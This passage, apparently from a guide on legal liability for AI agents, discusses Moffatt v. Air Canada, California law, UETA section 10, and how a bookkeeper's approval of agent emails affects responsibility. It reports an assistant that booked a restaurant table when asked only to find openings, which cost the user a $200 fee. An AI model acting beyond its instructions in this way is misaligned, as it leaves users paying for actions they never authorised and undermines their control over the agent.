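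An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot consent, so it isn't an agent in this sense. The Institute's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. This probably makes it harder for a company to disown a mistake by its software than one by a clerk, where it can sometimes argue that the clerk exceeded their authority and that the customer should have known.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a death in the family, that he could buy a ticket and claim a reduced fare afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy didn't allow this. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument, found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt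 about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave information, not an agent that took actions. But its reasoning would also apply if an agent wrongly told a customer he had until March to pay, and he lost money by relying on that.

California now bars companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously, according to Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*. Vogel, who runs a non-profit that promotes AI governance, also describes a proposal by US Senators Hawley and Murphy to extend federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage.

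Newer disputes involve agents that take actions. Vogel writes that the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table instead, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee. The restaurant had a booking in his name and probably couldn't have known he didn't want it. If Yeh has a good complaint, it is more likely to be against the assistant's maker than against the restaurant.

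### A chance to correct the error

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. Section 10 lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's "electronic agent" escape the consequences if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the error promptly, return anything they received, and not have benefited from it.

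Suppose a customer who owes $3,000 replies to a reminder and offers to pay $1,000 a month, but meant to write $100. If the agent accepts at once, the customer can probably withdraw under section 10. If the agent first asks the customer to confirm the figure, the customer can no longer use section 10 and has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

The relevant confirmation is the one shown to the customer. Section 10 covers errors made by the individual, so it would not obviously release the company from a bad offer that its own agent sent.

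The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without review by an individual. If the bookkeeper reviews every message before it goes out, the software may no longer meet that definition, and the customer may lose the special protection. A court might have to decide whether clicking "Allow" without reading counts as review.

### The legal effect of the bookkeeper's approval

Approval does little to change the company's responsibility to its customers. Whether or not she approved it, the company sent the demand for 4,500 dollars, and the customer whose debt became known has the same complaint. If the email was exactly the one she approved, the company can no longer argue that the agent exceeded its instructions, so her approval may weaken the company's position.

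Human approval can help a company when liability depends on whether it took reasonable care, as in *Moffatt*. A record that the approver compared each large balance with its invoice would be good evidence of care. So would a tested skill, or a script that blocks any email that doesn't match the accounts. But a log showing 200 approvals in four minutes could be used to argue that the company did not take reasonable care.

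Companies may have to keep these records for some time. Vogel cites a list of 59 agent incidents, compiled by the security firm Manifold, in which the median incident took 70 days to be discovered. A company that deleted its traces after a month would often have no record left of what the agent had read or what the reviewer had seen.

Approval could also affect a dispute with the agent's supplier. If a software fault attached the debtors' list, the supplier can argue that the company's bookkeeper looked at the email and approved it. In a crisis simulation that Vogel's organisation ran for executives, the mock company's contracts didn't specify who was responsible when an agent made a mistake. IMDA advises companies to set out in their contracts how they and outside suppliers divide obligations. For the reminders, the company and the supplier would agree beforehand whether the bookkeeper's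 approval shifts any of the loss from the supplier to the company.
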